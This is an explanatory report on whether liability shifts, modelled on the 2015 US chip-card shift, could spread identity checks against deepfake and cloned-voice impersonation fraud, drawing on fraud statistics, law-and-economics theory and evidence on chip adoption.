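# Liability shifts as a way to spread defences against AI-enabled impersonation

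## What is a liability shift, and what counts as AI-enabled impersonation?

A liability shift is a rule change that moves the cost of a fraud from one party to another, usually to encourage the use of a safeguard. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard used one in the United States from 2015 to get shops to accept chip cards. AI-enabled impersonation means deceiving someone by posing as a real person or organisation with a synthetic voice, face, video or text. Liability shifts are relevant to such impersonation because it often ends in a payment, and someone has to bear the loss.

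The best-known case took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), the South China Morning Post reported when Arup came forward as the victim. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. A police superintendent said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the criminals had worked from video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

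Police believed that the conference was a recording, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The employee and the fraudsters never interacted on screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. Arup later wrote that the criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images", so forged paperwork was also involved. A call to the real chief financial officer, on a number the firm already held, would probably have stopped the fraud.

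It is unclear how much of the money Arup recovered. Its 2024 accounts included a £25 million cost for the fraud. The transfers were worth roughly £20 million when the employee made them, which suggests that Arup had recovered little by the date of those accounts. The trade magazine Building reported that the firm had since declared the matter resolved and booked no exceptional item for it in 2025. "Resolved" could mean an insurance payment, a settlement or the end of the search for the money.

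### What a liability shift changes

Arup bore the loss itself. A liability shift would change who bears such a loss, as happened with payment cards in America. Suppose a criminal copies the data from a chip card's magnetic stripe and buys a $500 television with the copy. Under the old American rule, the bank that issued the card usually bore the $500 loss. Since the shift, the shop bears it if its terminal could not read chips.

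This is a technology-based rule, under which the party that lacks a named protection pays. Under an outcome-based rule, a party pays for the fraud whatever protections it used. Britain comes close to this by requiring payment firms to refund most deceived customers. A technology-based rule needs a protection that someone can name and inspect, such as a chip terminal. For impersonation, the equivalent would be deepfake-resistant verification, meaning an identity check that does not depend on whether a voice, face or message seems real. A simple example is calling back on a number already on file.

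### Who takes part in a payment

Three firms handle a card payment in a shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, the acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles the shop's card takings, and the network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two. The shop's terminal sends the card's data and the amount to the acquirer, which passes the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the issuer can take the money back from the shop through a chargeback. Issuers and acquirers agree to follow the network's rules, and acquirers bind shops to them by contract. A network can therefore move losses between the issuer's side and the shop's side by changing its rules, without new legislation.

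Bank transfers have no card network to rule on disputes. The payer instructs the payment firm that holds their account (the sending provider), which passes the money to the firm that holds the recipient's account (the receiving provider). Whereas a shop pulls in the money for a card payment, the payer pushes out a transfer and usually has no right of chargeback. After a fraud, getting the money back depends mostly on finding it before the criminals move it on.

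Criminals move the stolen money quickly. In March 2025 an employee of a company in Singapore signed a non-disclosure agreement and then joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of his chief executive. The next day he sent more than US$499,000 to a local corporate account. The account belonged to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use an account to pass money along, and more than US$494,000 soon left it for Hong Kong (Singapore Police Force, 2025). The victim raised the alarm quickly and police in the two cities recovered the money, a better outcome than in the Arup case.

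Other firms, such as phone companies, social media platforms and video services, carry the deception but take no part in the payment. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms, found that 66 per cent of transfer fraud cases started online and 17 per cent over telecommunications networks. The telecoms cases tended to be larger and made up 28 per cent of losses, against 32 per cent for online cases. UK Finance uses these figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost. It has an interest in that conclusion because its members pay the refunds, but the figures do show how much of a typical fraud happens before any bank sees it.

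### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

Unauthorised fraud is a payment made without the account holder's consent, such as a purchase with stolen card details. In authorised payment fraud, usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain, a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. Arup's 15 transfers were all authorised payment fraud, because an employee authorised to make payments gave the instructions.

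Britain lost £703.4 million to unauthorised fraud in 2025, in 3.81 million cases averaging about £184. Authorised fraud was less common but involved larger sums, with £576.4 million lost in 248,070 cases, or about £2,300 each. Banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud, whereas victims of authorised fraud got back 61 per cent of their losses that year.

A cloned voice can lead to either unauthorised or authorised fraud. A caller posing as the victim's bank may persuade the victim to share a one-time passcode, then use it to register the victim's card in a digital wallet and make purchases. Banks class that loss as unauthorised. If the same caller instead persuades the victim to move savings to a "safe account", the loss is authorised. Victims of the same lie can therefore have quite different claims to a refund, depending on whether they shared a code or sent the money themselves.

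### What impersonators do

Most people picture AI-enabled impersonation as a criminal fooling someone who knows the person being copied. The Arup fraud is the large example. A smaller one followed in May 2024, when an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly half an hour in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and then sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. Families face the same trick in "distress" calls, where a cloned voice imitates a child or grandchild in trouble. A convincing likeness matters a good deal in these cases because the victim remembers how the real person looks or sounds.

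Criminals also target organisations' identity checks, which may be automated. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a Hong Kong syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply online for loans from finance companies. Police arrested nine people over the scheme, which was worth HK$200,000 and was the first AI face-swapping case they had solved. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two sellers of fraud detection that worked with UK Finance on its annual report, describe "selfie injections" that get criminals past identity checks. Both companies have reason to stress such threats, and they give no figure for this one. A lender deceived in this way loses its own money, but the person whose identity the criminals used has to dispute the debt.

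Criminals who pose as a bank or a public official rely more on authority than on resembling a particular person. Few customers know what their bank's fraud team sounds like, so a criminal needs only a plausible script and a sense of urgency, which an ordinary human voice or a text message can convey. In the United States, a wave of messages about unpaid road tolls helped push up reports of government imposter scams by 40 per cent in 2025. AI may contribute to these scams mainly by making them more numerous and more fluent.

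An investment advertisement that uses a celebrity's cloned face is AI-enabled impersonation because the celebrity exists, but the term excludes a fraudster who invents a romantic partner, even with AI-made photographs. Official statistics do not follow this distinction, which is one reason to read them with care.

### How much money is involved, and how much of it involves AI

British victims lost £500.8 million from personal accounts and £75.6 million from business accounts to authorised fraud in 2025. Four types of impersonation, in the narrow sense, made up just under a quarter of these losses, down from more than half in 2020. Criminals posing as banks or the police took £55.5 million, those posing as other organisations £36.9 million, and those posing as a company's chief executive or another senior figure £5.6 million. Fake or altered invoices, in which the criminal usually poses as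 a supplier or tradesman, accounted for a further £41.3 million. Losses to all four types fell in 2025, and UK Finance (2026) put the drop in bank, police and other-organisation impersonation at 12 per cent.

Falling British losses are some evidence against the idea that cloned voices are already driving a boom in impersonation fraud. However, losses to investment scams, which include those that use a famous person's likeness, rose 40 per cent to £221.5 million. A rare large case can also exceed the total for a small category. Arup's loss alone was more than three times everything UK Finance recorded for chief-executive fraud in 2025.

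American figures are larger and still rising. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), collects fraud reports from the public. For 2025, the FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams, nearly three times the 2020 level. Almost $1 billion of this went to criminals posing as businesses and about $920 million to criminals posing as government. The losses came from more than a million reports and were up nearly 20 per cent in a year, according to a separate FTC (2026) notice to consumers. The FTC gave no breakdown for AI.

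The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It counted AI-related complaints for the first time that year and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the AI-related losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) with all losses for the types of crime most relevant to impersonation. Business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a company's email or other channels to divert its payments, is the category closest to the Arup case.

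| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

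So the documented share is small, about 1% for the categories closest to the Arup case. Distress calls with cloned voices, which get a lot of press, account for a little over $5 million.

The true share is unknown, and the FBI's label can both miss AI-enabled impersonation and include fraud that didn't involve it. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence. A victim who never suspected a synthetic voice will not mention one, while a victim of a bogus "AI trading" platform may well mention AI although nobody was impersonated. Investment fraud makes up about 70 per cent of the AI-related total. The FBI interprets the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had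 used no AI.

Police records elsewhere do little to settle it. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ21* reports that police received three deepfake fraud cases between January and November 2024, though one of them, an online-dating and cryptocurrency scheme, involved more than HK$360 million. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* (July 2026) says police keep no separate count of blackmail cases that use AI-made material, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime. Banks are no better placed, because they see a payment instruction and, at most, hear afterwards from a customer who cannot say whether the voice was real.

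This uncertainty makes any forecast of what a liability shift would save less reliable. It is a weaker objection to the shift itself, because a rule need not depend on whether the criminal used AI. Calling back on a known number catches both human and synthetic impersonators, and an investigator can establish whether anyone made that call long after the voice can no longer be examined.

A rule must name who should have made the check. In the Arup case, the candidates include the firm, the bank it paid from, the banks that held the five receiving accounts and perhaps the video service, and they are not equally able to install a protection. A large bank can rebuild its procedures in a year or two, but a small one may take longer, and criminals can seek out whoever is still unprotected. Late adopters would then face more fraud as well as new liability for the losses, and their customers could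 bear some of both. The question is whether a rule about losses can spread better verification without shifting the harm onto late adopters and the people who depend on them.

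## Why would moving a loss change anyone's security?

A firm will usually adopt a protection when it costs less than the losses it would save the firm. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, applied a similar test to accidents, treating a missed precaution as negligent if it would have cost less than the expected damage. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, write the test as B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss. Hand counted the whole loss, whoever suffered it, but a firm deciding what to buy counts only the part it will have to pay. Moving a loss can therefore change the firm's decision.

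Suppose a bank's customers lose $1 million a year to callers with cloned voices. For $300,000 a year, the bank could hold unusual transfers until someone has confirmed the request on a known number. This check would prevent 60 per cent of the losses, saving $600,000, twice its cost. If customers bear all the losses, however, the bank saves nothing and will not adopt the check. If the bank has to refund half the losses, it saves $300,000 and breaks even. The bank gains from the check only if it has to refund more than half.

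Customers can do little to fix this themselves. If the bank has 100,000 of them, each faces an expected loss of $10 a year and cannot buy a share of the bank's payment checks. They could move to a safer bank if they knew which banks were safer. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this problem with food poisoning. Diners who know only the average risk will not pay more at a careful restaurant, so the restaurant cannot recover the cost of its care and, without liability, all restaurants stay careless.

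Cash machines offer some evidence that liability affects how banks behave. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to give a refund or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. They suggest that bank staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. The comparison covers only two countries, which differed in other ways. It also doesn't quite fit the adoption condition, which would predict lower spending in Britain. Liability may affect how carefully a firm uses its protections as well as how much it spends on them.

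Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* found a similar pattern in FBI complaint data, with far smaller losses from crimes for which financial institutions are liable than from those for which they are not. This fits the theory, but the difference may instead arise because banks can spot a stolen card more easily than a deceived customer.

### Who should bear the loss

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". He wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. In the version he published with Jon Hirschoff in 1972, a court looks for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court need not decide whether that party should have prevented the particular accident,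 which makes cases cheaper. A liable manufacturer can also recover its costs through prices, so its customers in effect insure one another.

For impersonation, the cheapest cost avoider is often a bank, which can spread the cost of a check over thousands of payments. But most British transfer fraud starts online, according to the UK Finance figures, and a platform could probably remove a fake advertisement more cheaply than dozens of banks could stop the resulting payments.

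One response is to split losses evenly between the customer's bank, the receiving bank and the AI platform where AI played a role in the fraud, as Michael Hsu, then a leading US bank regulator, suggested in 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. But an even split can leave each party with too little at stake to invest in defences. In the example above, a bank bearing a third of the losses would save only $200,000 from a security check that costs it $300,000, so it would not adopt the check.

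Uncertainty about who will pay can also weaken protection. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will hold liable. A party that takes care bears the whole cost but also lowers the other's chance of having to pay, so both take too little care. Fines work better in this analysis, which assumes an ideal regulator, because a careless party pays whether or not an accident follows. A sending and a receiving provider could easily face the same uncertainty. A rule that assigns the check to one of them in advance would avoid much of the problem.

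### Strict liability, negligence and careful victims

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if its care fell below a set standard. Shavell showed that the choice between these rules affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it. Under negligence, drivers who meet the standard pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they drive too much. Strict liability makes drivers weigh the expected harm to pedestrians before each trip.

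The equivalent activity for a bank might be sending large instant transfers to new recipients. A bank under a negligence rule would make the required checks and then send as many of these transfers as customers wanted. A strictly liable bank would also have a reason to delay, cap or charge for the riskiest ones.

Victims can take care too, but they have no financial reason to if they always get their money back. Lawmakers can restore that reason by denying compensation to careless victims, which is known as a defence of contributory negligence. Careful pedestrians would still walk too many miles, however, because they would still be compensated. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both sides to behave efficiently, because each would have to bear the entire loss to do so. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose behaviour matters more.

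Shavell left out legal costs and assumed that people do not mind risk. Families who could lose their savings do mind, which strengthens the case for making a bank pay. Cloned voices strengthen that case further because they make a victim's care less effective. Payments Dive reported that Ying Lei Toh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, wrote that even vigilant consumers may miss scams as technology makes them more realistic. Customers can still protect themselves by hanging up and calling back, but they can no longer rely on noticing that something sounds wrong.

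### When security depends on other firms

A bank's own checks may not be enough to protect its customers. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a system whose safety depends on several parties. The system holds with probability *P(F)*, where *F* combines everyone's efforts. Each party receives value *v* if the system holds, and each unit of its effort *x* costs it *c*, so its expected payoff is *P(F)v − cx*.

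If *F* is the sum of the efforts, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. If *F* is the smallest effort, the least motivated party sets the level of security for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that party does. Anderson and Moore give the example of a medieval city under siege, where each family guards a stretch of wall and the laziest family determines how safe the city is. Adding families makes the city less safe, because one of them is more likely to be very lazy.

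Payment networks have both problems. The sending and receiving providers may each be able to stop the same transfer, so each is tempted to rely on the other. Criminals also need accounts to receive the money, and one bank that opens accounts carelessly can be used for frauds against the customers of every other bank.

Varian found that strict liability does not in general produce enough effort in a weakest-link system, because a party that receives full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and its inaction is enough to bring the system down. A negligence rule can produce enough effort. Suppose a court sets the standard of care at *x\**, the best level for two parties taken together, and a party that falls short pays the other's loss as well as its own. If the second party meets the standard, the first party's gain from slightly more effort is *(v₁ + v₂)P′(x)*, where *v₁* and *v₂*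 are the two parties' losses if the system fails and *P′(x)* is the resulting increase in the probability that it holds. This gain equals the two parties' combined cost of the extra effort, *c₁ + c₂*, at *x\** and is larger below it. The first party bears only *c₁*, so it always gains by coming up to the standard.

Some protections also do little good until other firms have them. Anderson and Moore note that if everyone waits for others to go first, nobody adopts. Two internet security protocols, SSH and IPsec, overcame this because they benefited each adopting firm internally. Firms can likewise benefit from call-backs without waiting for anyone else. A register of verified callers shared between banks would need a stronger push, because its value to each bank depends on others joining.

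A card network can provide a push by setting the rules for all its members, but its interests may differ from theirs. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, modelled a monopoly network that decides how much fraud loss shops must bear. Fraudsters intercept a payment with probability *x*. The shop invests *e* in detection at a cost of *C(e)* and catches the fraud with probability *q(e)*. An undetected fraud costs *L*, of which the shop bears a share *α*. If consumers bear none of the loss, the shop invests until *αxLq′(e) = C′(e)*, where one more dollar of spending saves it one dollar of expected loss. This is the adoption condition applied to each additional dollar.

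A larger *α* leads shops to spend more, but fewer of them accept the card. When consumers bear no liability and more spending always improves detection, the network makes shops bear as much of the loss as possible, which is also best for society. This result does not hold if shops are risk-averse, as small ones probably are. If the network can invest in detection itself, it may make shops bear more of the loss than is best for society, to capture the profit they gain from its investment. Creti and Verdier kept the probability of interception fixed for simplicity, so fraudsters in their model cannot respond to one shop's protection by moving to another shop, which is the main danger for late adopters.

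### Paying for a device or for a result

A technology-based rule works like negligence with a very specific standard, while an outcome-based rule is close to strict liability. The table shows the yearly cost under each rule for the bank in the earlier example, which has $1 million of customer losses. It compares the useful $300,000 check with an equally expensive one that stops only 5 per cent of the losses.

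| Rule | No check | Check that stops 60% | Check that stops 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim pays | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Outcome-based | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Technology-based | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Under the outcome-based rule, the bank's costs equal the total for the bank and its customers together, so its cheapest choice is also the best one overall. It buys the useful check and rejects the poor one. Under the technology-based rule, the bank would buy either check if the rule named it, because adoption removes the whole $1 million from its books however much fraud continues. Such a rule can spread protections quickly, including nearly useless ones.

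The technology-based rule also gives the bank no reason to do more once it has adopted the named check. Customers, or whichever party the rule names, bear the remaining $400,000 of losses. Criminals change their methods, and the check may stop working long before anyone rewrites the rule. An outcome-based rule rewards any method that reduces losses, including payment delays, better staff training and closing suspicious accounts. It also rewards turning away customers who are likely to become victims.

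Many rules fall between the two. Singapore and Australia require payment and telecoms firms to detect and prevent scams, and make them compensate customers only if they fail to do so, according to Cenfri's *Who bears the cost?*. These duties can cover more than one device, but firms and customers may disagree about what counts as meeting them.

### Four conditions

The first condition for a liability shift is a protection that works, as the poor check in the table illustrates.

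A liability shift also needs proof afterwards of who used the protection. A call-back leaves a record of the time, the number and the person who confirmed the payment, while an instruction to "watch out for deepfakes" leaves nothing to inspect. The bank usually holds the records, so the rule should count missing ones against the bank. Otherwise customers may be unable to disprove what the bank tells them, as happened to the British cash-machine users.

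A liability shift works best when the party that bears the loss can pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed inability to pay as one of the factors in choosing between liability and direct regulation. A payment firm with $250,000 of capital can lose no more than that, so it has little reason to spend $300,000 on a check, even if it faces $1 million of refunds. In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) judged that a lower maximum refund would reduce the risk to firms' finances while still covering about 90 per cent of losses by value.

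Finally, the rule has to cover the fraudster's alternatives. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower than the attacker's. A liability shift gives the defender more to lose, which lowers the defender's ratio and can make the attacker give up. With many defenders, an attacker can move to a firm, payment method or country where fraud is still worthwhile. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the benefits of Britain's refund rule exceeded its costs in the short term, but that some fraud may have moved outside the rule's scope.

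### Blaming or refusing customers

Firms can reduce their liability without reducing fraud. A defence of contributory negligence encourages customers to be careful, but it also gives banks a reason to look for carelessness. Cenfri's *Who is responsible?* notes that a customer who stores a PIN with the card may already have to share the loss. A bank could argue that any customer who did not hang up on a cloned voice was careless. Requiring the bank to prove serious carelessness would limit this, though banks would then pay some undeserving claims. Varian warns that payments set too high may even lead people to seek out the harm. A dishonest customer could also invent a scam.

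A bank that must refund scam losses may also drop customers who are unprofitable to keep. Suppose an account earns the bank $50 a year and its owner's expected scam losses are $150. If a check stops 60 per cent of those losses, the bank still expects to refund $60, so it loses $10 a year on the account. It may close the account or block the owner's payments, and people whom criminals often target, such as older customers, would be the most exposed. A technology-based rule removes this motive, because a bank with the required check owes nothing for the fraud that gets past it. But a small bank that cannot afford the check may stop offering the payment service.

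## How did the chip-card liability shift work, and what did it cost shops that were late?

The chip suited the American card networks' technology-based rule because it worked well against counterfeiting and because each payment left a record of whether the terminal had read the chip or the magnetic stripe.

### How a chip defeats copying

A magnetic stripe gives a terminal the same data at every swipe. A criminal who captures that data once can write it onto a blank card and shop with it until somebody notices, as Hydrick (2015) explained when the shift began, in *Embracing EMV Technology for Fraud Reduction and Loss Prevention*. Some criminals captured the data with skimmers, devices hidden in card readers, and others stole it in bulk by infecting shops' tills with malicious software.

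A card's chip is a small computer that holds a secret key. During a payment, the terminal passes it details such as the amount, and the chip uses the key to calculate a code valid only for that payment. The issuer checks the code and can decline the payment if it is wrong. A criminal who records the exchange gets only a used code, because the key never leaves the chip. Visa's leaflet for shops, *EMV Liability Shift*, described counterfeiting a chip card as "virtually impossible".

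The chip shows that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. It also does not protect online purchases, where the shopper types in the card's details. American issuers kept the magnetic stripe on their chip cards so that customers could use them at old terminals. Criminals could therefore still copy the stripe and use the copy at any shop without a chip reader.

### Who paid under the rule

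Before October 2015, card issuers were generally liable for counterfeit fraud in shops. From then on, liability depended on whether the issuer and the shop had each adopted the chip. The table shows the rule for counterfeit cards, based on *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017), a guide from the U.S. Payments Forum, a cross-industry body that supported the change.

| | Shop's terminal reads chips | Shop's terminal does not read chips |
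|---|---|---|
| **Issuer gave the customer a chip card** | Issuer pays | Shop pays |
| **Issuer gave the customer a stripe-only card** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

The networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in only one of the four cases, when a customer with a chip card used a shop without a chip terminal. That gave both issuers and shops a reason to adopt chips. An issuer kept paying for counterfeits everywhere until it sent out chip cards, which moved those losses to shops that could not read them. A shop gained nothing from a chip terminal while its customers had stripe-only cards, because the issuer paid anyway. Once customers had chip cards, the shop could move the losses back to the issuer by installing a terminal.

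Issuers therefore had a reason to go first, and they did. In May 2015, *The U.S. Migration to EMV*, a brief by Alter and Neumann for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cited estimates that about 75 per cent of credit cards and 40 per cent of debit cards would have chips by the autumn. In mid-2016 shops still lagged far behind issuers, according to American Banker's *Post-EMV Chargebacks Show No Sign of Slowing Down*.

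When a card's chip does not work, a shop's chip terminal can read the magnetic stripe instead, which the industry calls a fallback payment. If the shop's system labels the payment as a fallback and the issuer approves it, the issuer bears the loss from any fraud, but the shop bears it if an assistant types in the card number by hand.

### Lost and stolen cards

The networks had the same basic rule for counterfeits but different rules for lost and stolen cards. Visa and most domestic debit networks left those losses with the issuer. Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved them to the shop if the issuer had set the chip card to prefer a PIN and the shop's terminal could not take one.

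A shop could therefore buy a chip terminal without PIN entry and still pay when a thief used a stolen Mastercard, whereas the issuer paid if the stolen card was a Visa. The issuer also paid for a stolen Mastercard that it had set to prefer a signature. The shop could not control which card the thief used or how the issuer had set it up.

This part of the rule probably had little effect on credit cards, because most American banks chose signatures over PINs. Alter and Neumann reported that banks thought PINs would slow customers down and put them off. The average American cardholder had 3.7 credit cards, and few banks wanted theirs to be the only one that needed a PIN. Retailers and consumer groups objected that a signature did little to stop a thief. In 2018 the networks dropped the signature requirement, so many chip payments now involve no check on who is holding the card.

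### Dates and exemptions

The four big networks announced the shift in 2011 and 2012. It began for shops on 1 October 2015, except at American Express, which started about two weeks later. Cash machines followed in October 2016 for Mastercard and October 2017 for Visa. The networks gave fuel pumps until October 2020, then moved that date to April 2021 during the pandemic.

Other countries had started moving to chip cards much earlier. Britain began in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006. France announced a national change in 2003 and finished in 2006, while Mexico began in 2006 and Canada in 2008. Governments often drove the change in these countries through initiatives or mandates, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In the United States, the payments industry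 led the change and no law required anyone to take part, so a shop could keep its old terminal for as long as it was willing to bear the losses.

A government push can accompany a liability shift, and the contrast with other countries is partly a matter of degree. American Express later told a court that the networks had used the same or similar shift dates in several other markets.

### How quickly chip payments spread

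Hayashi found that "chip-to-chip" payments, in which a chip card sends its data to a chip terminal, rose from under 5 per cent of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. For prepaid debit cards, the share rose from almost zero to 60 per cent. Prepaid cards may have lagged partly because of cost, as Alter and Neumann reported that a chip card could cost ten times as much to make as a stripe card.

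Seven years was quick for the United States, which had an estimated 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals to replace, but slow compared with Britain's four. In 2022 the United States was still behind every region except Asia-Pacific in chip use. By then, almost all in-person card payments in western Europe, Canada and Latin America were chip-to-chip.

It is hard to say how much of the rise the liability shift caused. Data breaches also gave shops and banks a reason to act. The retailer Target announced a breach in December 2013, and the networks later argued in court that it changed the minds of merchants who had resisted the cost of chips. The networks also said that legislators had pressed them to go faster. They had an interest in this account, because they were defending themselves against a claim that they had imposed the shift together. But Alter and Neumann also described breaches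 as expensive for both sides, since shops paid for legal advice and customer notices and banks paid to replace cards. Contactless payment probably helped later, because shoppers who wanted to tap a card or phone gave shops another reason to replace old terminals.

The best evidence that liability mattered is that chip use varied by type of shop. In the first year of the shift, chips accounted for 46 per cent of in-person sales by value at grocery stores and 32 per cent at department stores, but only 13 per cent at restaurants, which faced much lower losses on magnetic-stripe payments. At fuel stations, whose pumps were still exempt, the share was 1 per cent. These figures come from *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). They fit the idea that shops adopt a protection when it saves them more than it costs, but size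 could explain some of the pattern, since Walmart, Target and Costco were among the few retailers with chip terminals in place by May 2015.

### What late shops lost

Hayashi and colleagues also measured how much fraud the shift moved onto shops. They collected data from processors that handle shops' card payments, covering a year before the shift (October 2013 to September 2014) and the first year after it (October 2015 to September 2016). The first sample covered a little over 20 per cent of the country's signature-based payments on the Visa and Mastercard networks, and the second about 30 per cent. The two samples included only some of the same processors, so some of the change could reflect a different mix of shops. In the second sample, chips accounted for 26 per cent of in-person sales, close to the national figure of 27 per cent.

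Shops' fraud losses on in-person payments rose more than sixfold, from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points of sales. Shops that still read stripes bore nearly all of this. In the first year of the shift, shops lost 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Criminals went for expensive goods. Shops lost about two in every 10,000 stripe payments, but those payments were on average about four times the usual size. These losses exclude what shops recovered. Issuers took back 8.24 basis points of in-person sales as fraud, and shops won back about a sixth of that by contesting the chargebacks.

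The 0.02 figure is so low mainly because issuers pay for most fraud on chip payments. It measures how well a chip terminal protected the shop from liability, and is little guide to how much fraud the chip prevented.

After the shift, a shop that takes $500,000 a year in card payments would expect to lose about $460 a year to fraud if it read only stripes, and $1 if it read only chips. Before the shift, it would have lost about $50. The table applies this calculation to the types of shop in the study. Loss rates are in basis points of in-person sales, and the chip share is for the first year of the shift.

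| Type of shop | Loss rate before the shift | Loss rate on stripe payments after it | Yearly loss on $500,000 of stripe sales | Chip share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department, discount and clothing | 1.41 | 25.43 | $1,270 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drugs | 0.51 | 12.56 | $630 | 46% |
| Airlines, hotels and car hire | 3.25 | 8.96 | $450 | 18% |
| Fuel stations | 1.31 | 5.29 | $260 | 1% |
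| Restaurants and bars | 0.98 | 2.99 | $150 | 13% |
| All shops | 1.02 | 9.24 | $460 | 26% |

Alter and Neumann put the price of a chip terminal at between $200 and $1,000. An average shop with one till would recover that in between five months and a little over two years. A department store with the same sales would recover the price of even the most expensive terminal in less than ten months. A restaurant could take more than six years. These prices exclude installation, new software and staff time, and a shop with four tills needs four terminals. On cost alone, many restaurants may have been right to put off buying.

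These are averages, and a shop's actual losses depended on whether criminals found it. One family's four Milam's Market grocery stores in the Miami area and its liquor store received 88 chargebacks within about five months of the shift, which cost more than $10,000 with fees, Digital Transactions reported. Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks* reports that they had received 220 chargebacks by the end of June 2016 and blamed 212 of them on the shift.

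### Did criminals target late shops?

Shops that were late to install chip readers could lose more for two reasons. Card issuers could pass on fraud losses that they used to absorb, and criminals could commit more fraud at those shops. Hayashi and colleagues thought the first reason explained most of the increase in losses, because the total rate of fraud on stripe payments, whoever bore it, did not rise over the same period.

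They found a possible sign of the second at fuel stations, where losses quadrupled although the shift did not yet apply. They suggested that criminals had stepped up attacks on the stripe while they still could. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their fuel-station category covers service stations as well as automated pumps, and the tills inside were probably subject to the 2015 date. Visa, Mastercard and American Express could also hold pump operators liable for excessive fraud under older, separate programmes, according to the U.S. Payments Forum.

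Randy Vanderhoof, the forum's director, was more definite, telling American Banker in mid-2016 that chargebacks were still rising at shops without chip readers "as the fraudsters shift to the least secure merchants". Both explanations could be true, since criminals could concentrate on fewer unprotected shops without raising the total.

A PIN seems to have protected shops almost as well as a chip did. Hayashi and colleagues found that fraud chargebacks on PIN debit payments in shops stayed below 0.02 basis points, even when the terminal read the magnetic stripe. This may be partly because PIN debit networks usually have no chargeback process, although they can reverse payments. Still, most shops needed a chip terminal to avoid liability for counterfeit chip cards, whatever other protection they had.

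### Why shops were late

Some shops did not know the shift was coming. A few months before the deadline, a third of the small businesses in a survey by Aite Group, a research firm, had not heard of the chip standard. A little over 60 per cent of the rest had finished the change or started it, or only about four in ten of all those surveyed. Other shops knew about the shift but misjudged its cost. Max Milam, who ran the Miami grocery business, said he had known about the move to chips but nobody had told him how much of the cost would fall on shops.

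Debit cards caused a further delay. American rules require every debit card to work on at least two unconnected networks, so that shops have a choice. Visa and Mastercard controlled the chip technology and could have shut out the smaller domestic networks. The two companies did not begin signing agreements to let the smaller networks use it until February 2014, less than two years before the shift. Banks also had to program debit cards to work with several networks, which made debit cards slower to issue than credit cards.

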